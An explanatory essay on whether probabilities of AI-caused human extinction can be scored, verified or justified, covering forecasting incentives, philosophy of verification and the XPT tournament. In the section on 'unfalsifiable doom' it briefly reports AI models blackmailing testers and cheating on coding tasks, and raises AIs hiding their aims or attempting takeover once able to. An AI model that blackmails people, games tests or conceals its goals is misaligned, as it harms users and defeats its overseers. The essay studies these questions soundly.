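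Tsakas has a cleverer proposal, which is to have people bet on a related event. Suppose a woman's husband is paralysed, and she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. She would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery would be a misleading guide to how likely she thinks it is. Now suppose he is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Tsakas would have her bet on whether he got the placebo, once on the assumption that he recovers and once on the assumption that he doesn't. Within each bet his health is fixed, so money is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses.

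Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. She should then say there is a 25% chance he got the placebo if he recovers, and about a 56% chance if he doesn't. From those two answers and the known 50% chance, anyone can calculate her original 10%.

In principle, this method would work at any s above 0 for a takeover that leaves survivors, because a low value of money would shrink her gains and losses equally. But one of the two bets pays out only if the takeover happens. If the takeover causes extinction, nobody can pay her, so she has no reason to think carefully about that bet.

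The remaining proposals avoid paying anyone after the catastrophe. People who expect survival can pay their opponents in advance. Organisers can also score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) recommends.

### Do real forecasters shade their numbers?

At least one forecaster in the top 1% on the site CSET-Foretell has said openly that he responds to incentives like these. He was forecasting whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if the question resolved YES, but that a NO would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care. Sempere and Lawsen concluded that he had stopped reporting his true probabilities. He had a reason to forecast too high because a YES could be scored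 much sooner than a NO. By the same reasoning, forecasters have a reason to forecast too low on AI takeover if a YES can never be scored.

The evidence on extinction questions is mostly jokes. Under jzima's Metaculus question about extinction before 2100, one user commented that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be interested in the result if humanity died out. He called this a "pseudo humorous comment".

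Neither Metaculus nor Manifold has a technical solution. In an online discussion of prediction markets, a commenter who appeared to speak for Metaculus said that the site encourages people to enter their true beliefs on questions like this. The written criteria for Manifold's 2030 market cover only a NO resolution. The market's creator confirmed that extinction should count as YES, but said he couldn't promise that anyone would be able to resolve it that way.

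The collective forecast on jzima's question was already 1% in January 2025, with a displayed range of 0.1% to 8%. Shading would produce a figure this low, but so would honest forecasters who thought extinction very unlikely.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* is slightly more informative. In October 2024, its 70 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If all forecasters were weighted equally, half were at 1% or below and the other half averaged at least 25%. So a good number of people were clearly not entering the lowest number they could. We can't tell whether the low half entered numbers below what they believed or simply thought extinction was less likely.

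Some people suspect distortion because Metaculus forecasts on related questions are inconsistent. The Manifold user jack multiplied five of them, from the arrival of weak AGI to the extinction of a catastrophe's survivors, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction through AI within the decade, when Metaculus's forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%. He thought the true product should be even higher because the five steps are correlated. But a commenter in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that such gaps may again only mean that different users answered each question.

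There is also some evidence against widespread shading. Another Metaculus question is about whether humanity would die out within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million. Nobody could score a YES there either, so strategic forecasters should enter a forecast near zero. In October 2025, the collective forecast of the 44 people who had answered was 22%. They could be wrong, but they don't seem to have been trying to maximize their scores.

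*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The superforecasters' matching 1% makes it less likely that Metaculus's points alone explain its figure, but this is weak evidence because nobody could have confirmed a YES in that tournament either.

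Forecasters might also shade their numbers without meaning to. Sempere and Lawsen looked at a GJ Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, and found that the early forecasts were too high, as the site's flawed scoring rule would encourage. They didn't think anyone had done this deliberately. People may learn which habits score well. One such habit is copying the crowd, and Sempere and Lawsen report that a new user could reach Metaculus's top 100 within months just by entering the community median. If the first forecasters on a question shade their numbers, those who copy them will unknowingly repeat the error.

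The usual reply is that forecasters care about honesty and reputation as well as points. Suppose a forecaster's dislike of misreporting grows with the square of the gap between q and p, and let h be the strength of this dislike relative to her interest in the score after a NO. With s = 0, she minimises (1 − p)q² + h(q − p)², and her best report is h·p / (h + 1 − p). If her credence is 20%, she reports about 11% when the two motives are equally strong (h = 1) and about 19% when honesty matters ten times as much to her (h = 10).

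For a question that closes in 2100, h is probably large even for people with ordinary scruples, because most of today's forecasters won't live to see their points. The reply is therefore quite convincing for jzima's question, but less so for a question with a deadline in 2030, where the points for a NO arrive soon enough for forecasters to want them.

Reputation is less dependable than honesty, because people react to a number as soon as they hear it, whether or not it is right. A forecaster may prefer to say 1% among sceptical colleagues and 20% among alarmed ones. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that standard scoring models assume an expert cares only about her score, when she may also care about the decision her forecast will influence. For example, someone who wants strict regulation of AI has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and someone with shares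 in an AI company has a reason to play it down.

Some people forecast even when they can't gain any points. The Metaculus question *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) is due to resolve on 1 January 3001, and if humanity does go extinct, no human will be able to score either answer. Ninety-three people have forecast on it, and their collective answer is 40%. The scoring rule gives them no reason to lie or to think hard about the question.

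## Does a forecast mean anything if nobody could confirm it?

Some people doubt that a sentence about extinction describes a fact, that a probability attached to it measures anything, or that anybody has enough evidence to prefer 10% to 1%. The tidied version of Hubinger's forecast, "AI will have killed every human by 9 September 2036", is a good test of these doubts because its wording is clear, but nobody would be alive to score it YES if it came true.

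### Stars with nobody to see them

In the 1920s and 1930s the philosophers of the Vienna Circle argued that a sentence states a fact only if some experience could settle it. They used this principle, *verificationism*, to dismiss claims such as "There is a God" as empty. A sceptic could turn it on Hubinger's forecast like this:

1. A sentence states a fact only if some possible experience would show that it is true.
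2. Nobody could experience the evidence that every human is dead, because that person would be dead too.
3. So the sentence states no fact, and there is nothing for the 10% to be a probability of.

The answer depends on what "could" means. Lewis (1934), in *Experience and Meaning*, considered the claim that the stars would keep to their courses even if every mind disappeared from the universe. No human can verify this, but Lewis called that "merely a predicament", which stops people from being sure of the claim without affecting its meaning. He separated two senses of "verifiable". In the first, we know what evidence would confirm the claim if somebody were there to see it. In the second, we can get to that evidence, step by step, from where we are now. A claim only has to be verifiable in the first sense to be meaningful, though knowing whether it is true may require the second.

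Even Moritz Schlick, the Circle's leading figure, accepted the distinction. In *Meaning and verification*, Schlick (1936) said that the obstacle in the case of the stars was "merely empirical". He held that a sentence lacks meaning only if it describes something logically impossible, as in "The child was naked, but wore a long white nightgown". "Rivers flow uphill" has a meaning, although the laws of nature make it false. Both men used the example of the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. It would be odd to think that claims about its mountains had no meaning until then.

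So it matters whether no one *will* check a claim or no one *could*. Nobody will ever find out how many raindrops fell on Paris on a given day in 1700, but there was a number. Likewise, a forecast of human extinction is true or false even if nobody ever checks it. This is an easier case than Lewis's because some minds might remain. A visitor from another planet could look for survivors and find none, and so could the AI that killed humanity.

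Schlick also allowed that a sentence can get its meaning from how people could falsify it, and anyone alive on 10 September 2036 will have falsified Hubinger's forecast. Lewis reports that the positivists also considered the contrary of a meaningless claim meaningless. If the forecast were meaningless, "Somebody will be alive on 10 September 2036" would be meaningless too, but anyone alive that day can confirm it.

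AI systems that took over and forged the news would still leave traces on servers, which somebody could find in principle. The verificationist has a better case if the takeover is so well hidden that no record, machine or later event would ever differ from those in a world without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, even Lewis thought that the idea of a reality that experience could neither confirm nor disconfirm in principle had no meaning.

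In *Theology and Verification* (1960), the philosopher of religion John Hick pointed out that belief in life after death can be confirmed but never refuted. If people survive their own deaths, they will find out that they have, but if they don't, nobody will ever discover the mistake. Hick imagined two travellers on the same road, one of whom believes that it leads to a Celestial City. Nothing on the way settles their argument, but they will learn who was right when they turn the last corner. A forecast of extinction has the opposite problem, because people could find out that it was wrong, but nobody would be left to confirm that it was right.

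Hick also describes a geologist who predicts that ice will cover the Earth in 15 million years. The ice comes, but humanity has died out by then. Hick thinks people could call the prediction "verified" or not, and he chooses to reserve the word for something that a person does. On that usage, the prediction came true but nobody verified it, and we can describe a correct forecast of extinction the same way without adding anything more.

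The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* explains that Hick accepted the Vienna Circle's verification principle only for the sake of argument. There is little reason to accept it today. Mavrodes (1964), in *God and Verification*, complained that every version either let in all sentences or shut out many ordinary ones. A well-known trick shows how a version can let in every sentence. Suppose a sentence counts as meaningful if, together with some other premise, it implies an observation that the premise doesn't imply alone. Take "The absolute is lazy" and add the premise "If the absolute is lazy, this page is white". Together they imply that this page is white, so the nonsense sentence counts as meaningful.

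### A bet that nobody can settle

Someone can agree that extinction would be a fact and still deny that a 10% forecast of it measures anything. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept. Her probability is 10% if she would either buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. He wanted people to be able to settle the bet without dispute. If a probability is nothing more than a betting price, and nobody could settle a bet on extinction if it happened, then she has no price for extinction and therefore no probability.

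This goes further than the problem of *state-dependent utility*, in which she has a credence but her bets don't accurately reflect it. A strict follower of de Finetti would say she has no credence apart from her bets.

De Finetti had a good reason for his definition, which turns a private feeling into something other people can observe and explains why probabilities obey rules. Someone who pays 10 cents for a ticket on YES and 95 cents for a ticket on NO spends $1.05 on a pair that pays exactly $1. This argument loses its force for extinction, because nobody will redeem the YES ticket.

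Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had offered a broader account in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He thought betting was basically the right idea but too crude, since people may dislike gambling and an extra pound matters less to the rich. He started instead from a person's preferences among the ways the whole world might turn out. In one of his examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could ask somebody in a distant field. The further he would walk to ask, given how much he would mind taking the wrong road, the less confident he must be, so his choice reveals his credence without a bet.

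Ramsey's method works for extinction because a person can care today about a world she won't see, as people do when they write wills. Suppose she is considering the claim "AI will kill everyone unless governments halt its development". Halting would have a certain cost but would guarantee survival. If she is exactly undecided about whether to halt, then

credence × loss from extinction = cost of halting.

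If she thinks extinction would be 50 times as bad as the halt, her credence is 1/50, or 2%. Nobody has to collect anything after a catastrophe, because her reward for halting is avoiding the catastrophe. However, as with a bet, an observer can't work out her credence from her choice alone. He also has to learn how bad she thinks extinction would be, perhaps by asking her.

The philosopher James Joyce removed preferences from the argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). He treats a credence as an estimate of a sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A 10% credence that every human will be dead in 2036 is closer to the truth than a 1% credence if that happens, and further away if it doesn't, whether or not anyone works out the distance.

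Joyce used this idea to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 10% and survival 80%. Using squared distance, as in the Brier score, her total error is 1.45 if extinction happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. If she had said 15% and 85%, her error would have been 1.445 or 0.045. The second forecast is closer to the truth either way, even if nobody is left to notice. De Finetti had used similar arithmetic to calculate a penalty for the forecaster, but Joyce's argument doesn't require one.

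Philosophers still argue over which measures of distance are acceptable. A verificationist would also object that "closer to the truth" means nothing if nobody can find out the truth, so Joyce's argument depends on Lewis having been right about the stars. The argument can also only rule out probabilities that don't fit together. A forecaster who gives takeover a 1% chance and no takeover 99% is as coherent as one who says 10% and 90%, and we need evidence to choose between them.

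### Can anyone justify the number?

The best-known attack on the evidence comes from two Princeton computer scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, have no objection in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They object to governments acting on these ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject.
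2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, to a reliable theory or to her own record.
3. For extinction by AI, she has none of these.
4. So governments should not base restrictions on her number.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a *reference class*, a set of similar cases such as drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. A defender of the forecasts could say that poor comparisons still support a wide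 range of estimates, but a range that includes both 0.1% and 10% is not much help to a minister.

A forecast can sometimes rest on a theory instead of past cases. No asteroid has ended human civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers try to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these predictions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. The predictions also don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

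That leaves the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI takeover. They also offer a thought experiment about rare events. Forecasters F and G both know each event's true probability, but G never forecasts below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that F would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

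These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would usually be enough to put F ahead under either rule. That is a lot of questions, but somebody could ask them. The results would still only show who was good at forecasting rare events in general, and it would remain doubtful whether that skill applies to AI.

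Without an agreed method, the estimates vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

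Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also think the logarithmic score leads forecasters to give higher probabilities, because it penalizes a mistaken 0% infinitely. That may be true for rare events that people survive, but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to be penalized.

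Premise 1 may be more controversial than the points about evidence. It puts the burden of justification on whoever wants a restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor are open about this. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. This is a familiar principle of liberal politics, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks that inaction could also wrong people, by leaving them to die, may want the burden shared.

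A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but that is also a forecast about existential risk, with no better reference class than the others. Their fallback is to favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The reader replied that governments should also check whether those policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

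In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again denied that the probabilities had a proper foundation. They recommended *resilience*, meaning policies that help society cope with whatever happens. Resilience is useful against many dangers, but a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on it and how much of that to spend on AI, which requires some view of which dangers are likely.

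### Can anything count against a theory of doom?

A different complaint is that believers in doom would keep their theory whatever happened. Its classic form comes from Flew's *Theology and Falsification*. Two explorers find a clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one insists that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find nobody. The believer says that the gardener must be invisible, then that he has no scent and feels no shocks. The other explorer finally asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all.

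Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI company that reports that its critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems alien preferences, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, though they don't demand a test on a superintelligence itself.

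So the issue is whether the theory makes such predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases that they say fit it, including a model that blackmailed people in tests, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so these cases suggest human drives more than alien ones. They add that the theory "would most naturally predict" that users would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, but millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, do.

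It is hard to argue both that the theory can't be tested and that the friendly behaviour of today's systems counts against it, since the second claim implies that the theory can be tested. Barnett and colleagues' best answer is that the theory failed its natural test and its defenders then reinterpreted it. They say Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and have since claimed that their theory was always compatible with this.

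*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply posted online, suggests that AIs might not try to take over unless they knew they could. This could be an excuse of the invisible-gardener kind, but it also implies that AIs should try more often once they know they have a chance, which researchers can test. Under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, another commenter objected to counting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can justify some belief, as they do for asteroids, but the asteroid theory became credible because people had observed impacts.

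Nobody can confirm the forecast "AI will have killed every human by 2036", but the theory behind it may also predict what researchers will find next year, so the two should be assessed separately. Suppose someone has a 10% credence in a theory that makes extinction likely. She thinks a planned test has an 80% chance of catching a model hiding its aims if the theory is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Her credence should rise to about 18% if the test catches the model and fall to about 3.6% if it catches nothing.

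Flew's complaint applies equally to someone who would say 10% after either result and to an optimist who would say 0.1% after either. The break-in at Hugging Face came eight months after the essay, and both camps could explain it afterwards. It is better evidence for or against the views of people who had said beforehand how likely such an incident was.

### What a report of 10% commits you to

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. Her other forecasts have to be consistent with that. She can't give the 2040 Olympics more than a 90% chance of taking place. If she believes that only superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that there is a 30% chance of anyone building it by then, she must believe that, if it is built, there is a one in three chance it will kill everyone by that date. If she finds that too high, she has to lower the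 10% or raise the 30%, and she can do this now, without anyone to resolve the question.

She is also committed to some choices about precautions. Suppose officials are considering a rule that would delay the most powerful AI systems by a year, and they want to save as many of the roughly 8 billion people alive as possible. They estimate that 3 million people would die because the delay would make new medicines arrive later, and that the rule would remove one hundredth of whatever risk there is that AI kills everyone this century.

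If the risk is 10%, the rule lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 8 million lives on average, so the officials should adopt the rule. If the risk is 1%, the rule saves only 800,000 lives on average and leads to 3 million deaths, so they should reject it. The average number of lives saved equals the number lost at a risk of 3.75%. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 3%, just below this threshold, while the more worried experts gave 12%, well above it.

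The answer depends just as much on how well the rule works. If it halved the risk, it would save 40 million lives on average even if the risk were only 1%, and both forecasters should support it. If the risk were 0.01%, it would save 400,000 on average, and the officials should reject it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, though many people would call both small. They mention that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

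The other figures in the example are guesses too. Another reader of their essay pointed out that officials need to know what one more rule would change, and a p(doom) doesn't show this. With climate change, officials can compare a policy with a world where nobody tries to cut emissions. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. So officials need a separate estimate of the rule's effect, and that estimate, the "one hundredth" in the example, may be even harder to justify than the 10%.

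Still, a forecaster who says 10% and opposes the rule owes her colleagues an explanation. She might think that the delay would cause 10 million deaths, that developers would ignore the rule, or that a government shouldn't trade lives in this way. If she accepts the officials' figures and their aim but votes against the rule, they can reasonably ask whether she believes her own number.

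## Can a track record show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust?

Officials choosing between a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 1% would normally check which has forecast better in the past. This doesn't work for extinction, because whoever gave the lower number always has the better record.

### Why the optimist always leads

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If people are alive in January 2031, the resolver enters NO. The worried forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04 and the sceptic gets 0.001² = 0.000001. Lower scores are better, so the sceptic wins easily.

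The sceptic would win even if the forecaster who warned of catastrophe had been right about the danger. Suppose there are five equally likely futures and AI kills everyone in one of them. Lower scores are better, and the sceptic is ahead in the four futures where people survive. In the fifth, he would score 0.998 and she would score 0.64, but nobody would be alive to record either. Over all five futures, her average would be 0.16 and his would be 0.20, so hers was the better forecast. People never see that average, because they only see scores from futures in which they survived.

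Forecasters also check their *calibration*, meaning whether the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. On extinction questions the recorded frequency is always 0%, so a worried forecaster will look badly calibrated however careful she was.

The tilt can also affect a general ranking. Suppose the two forecasters do equally well on 50 ordinary questions, with an average Brier score of 0.15, and then answer ten extinction questions with the probabilities above. His average falls to 0.125 and hers to 0.132. This small gap comes entirely from the extinction questions, which nobody could have scored against him.

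In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of 2030 at one in a million, while one superforecaster initially put it at 21.9%. The lowest forecast was 0%, though that may be rounded. If humanity reaches 2031, as it probably will, anyone who entered exactly 0% will get a perfect score on this question, although nobody could have had good grounds for complete certainty.

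### How much a survived deadline shows

To work out how far to change her mind, which a ranking doesn't show, an onlooker can compare the probabilities the two forecasters gave to survival. The sceptic gave it 99.9% and the worried forecaster gave it 80%. The *likelihood ratio* is therefore 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. If she had thought the two equally likely to be right, her odds on the sceptic move from 1:1 to 1.25:1, so she should now think the sceptic has about a 56% chance of being right.

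That is a modest change, although the worried forecaster's Brier score was 40,000 times the sceptic's. The logarithmic score is a better guide here. The sceptic scores −0.001 and the worried forecaster −0.223, a gap of 0.222, which is the logarithm of 1.25.

Evidence of this kind adds up, so someone who keeps predicting doom and being wrong does lose credibility. If the worried forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction before each of ten successive deadlines, she thinks humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving them all, while the sceptic thinks it has a 99% chance. After ten survived deadlines, the likelihood ratio is about 9 in the sceptic's favour, and the onlooker should be about 90% confident that the sceptic is right.

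Most worried forecasters give a probability of catastrophe by a single distant date. Suppose one of them puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over the years. That implies only about a 3% chance in the first decade. If an onlooker starts out 50% confident that a sceptic is right instead, ten years of survival would raise that confidence to barely 51%. If the forecaster thinks the danger begins only when somebody builds superintelligence, uneventful years before then are even weaker evidence about who is right.

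The same applies to the failed doomsday scenarios that optimists listed in September 2026, such as the population explosion and the Y2K bug. Those failures count against the people who confidently predicted disaster and against the theories they used. They count against a forecast about AI only to the extent that it relies on similar reasoning.

### Survivors can only observe survival

Someone might object that the NO shows nothing, because nobody could have been around to observe a YES. On this view, people were bound to observe a NO, and an observation that was bound to happen can't be evidence.

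The philosopher John Leslie had a good reply to this kind of argument. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to dismiss his survival for that reason. He should suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, since that would make his survival far more likely. He was alive before they fired and could have estimated his chance of surviving. People alive in 2026 and waiting for the end of 2030 are in the same position, so their survival would be real evidence, though weak.

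Inferring a low risk from the distant past is more controversial, because nobody was there at the start to wait for the outcome. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often such disasters happen from the record of past ones, but nobody could be here to find a disaster that had wiped out all life on Earth. The paper concludes that people systematically underestimate how often disasters of this kind occur. It uses the term *anthropic shadow* for the histories that no observer could have in her past.

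To see how the shadow works, imagine 1,000 planets with simple life, each with a 50% chance of a huge asteroid strike. Nine in ten strikes kill everything. Asteroids hit 500 planets, and life survives on 50 of them. Intelligent beings later evolve on those 50 and on the 500 that escaped, so 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a crater. Anyone who used that share to estimate the chance of a strike would get 9%, when the true figure is 50%.

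This resembles *survivorship bias*, as when someone judges investment funds only by those that haven't closed. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that there are catastrophes nobody could discover in their own past, but denies that this biases risk estimates from the historical record in the way survivorship bias would.

To see how he could be right, suppose the inhabitants of one planet find no crater. They don't know whether strikes are common (a 50% chance, as above) or rare (a 10% chance), and they initially thought both equally likely. If strikes are rare, asteroids hit 100 of the 1,000 planets and life survives on ten of those, so 910 planets are inhabited, 900 of them without a crater.

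| | Strikes are rare | Strikes are common |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inhabited later | 910 | 550 |
| Inhabited, with no crater | 900 | 500 |

If the inhabitants count only inhabited planets, they should expect to find no crater 99% of the time if strikes are rare (900 out of 910) and 91% if they are common (500 out of 550). The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so they should put the probability that strikes are rare at 52%. Their clean record is very weak evidence that strikes are rare, because almost any inhabited planet would have one in either case.

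If they count all 1,000 planets, the ratio is 900 to 500, or 1.8, and they should assign "rare" a probability of 64%. An astronomer who watched their planet from a safe distance and saw no strike would reach the same figure.

The two answers differ in whether the inhabitants treat their own existence as evidence. More planets end up inhabited if strikes are rare, 910 compared with 550, and adding this evidence exactly makes up for the evidence lost to the shadow. Their existence counts as evidence even if the universe is large enough to have inhabitants somewhere in either case, because they know that this particular planet is inhabited, which is likelier if strikes are rare.

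If Ćirković and colleagues are right, people can't simply infer a low risk of total destruction from a long, quiet past, though they can still count smaller disasters that would have left observers alive. The past is ordinary evidence, however, if Thomas is right. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a trillion, so the risk from natural causes must usually have been far lower.

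Neither view makes much difference to estimates of the risk from AI. No AI could have killed everyone before there were computers, so 300,000 years of human survival is almost no evidence about that risk. AI might have been dangerous for only the last few years, and people were already alive when those years began, as Leslie's prisoner was before the firing squad shot.

### A tournament with some questions that people could check

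A forecaster who is good at predicting elections, prices and scientific progress may also be good at judging the risk of extinction, so those questions might show who is reliable even if extinction questions can't.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether a track record shows whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, whose good records came from questions that resolved within about two years. The rest were experts, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. (The institute's posts are inconsistent about whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse.) The participants answered 172 questions, on topics ranging from extinction by 2100 to the price of hydrogen in 2024.

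*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had said and could revise their forecasts once more. For long-run questions, the organisers partly relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting what another skilled group will forecast.

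Besides extinction, the tournament asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

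*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of the disagreement about AI may come from how fragile forecasters think humanity is, or from how they handle small probabilities, and have little to do with AI itself.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when a result was less likely to embarrass them. They report that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

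This fits the idea that people are less careful when nobody can check them, but careful forecasters could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that only a much more powerful AI could kill everyone should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics who gave a tiny probability for 2100 were equally safe from embarrassment.

### Who took part, and how they answered

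The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% did, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader of the institute's announcement guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risk.

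Some participants doubted the quality of the debate. In comments on an Astral Codex Ten post about the results, one said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't really one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A biology expert said he had gone along with what everyone else predicted about AI. Another participant thought most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. These are a few people's memories, but they make it less surprising that the discussion changed so little.

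The phrasing of a question can also affect forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages, perhaps because 1% already feels very low to someone choosing a percentage. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because the experts had mostly thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

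### How the first 38 answers came out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

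However, the two groups made different mistakes. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
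|---|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

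The Olympiad result alone is better evidence about who understood AI progress than one survived deadline is about who understood extinction. Its ratio of 3.7 is about what six survived deadlines would give in the earlier comparison between 20% and 0.1%. If the four AI results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But faster progress in language models would raise all four results, so they aren't independent and the real figure is probably much lower.

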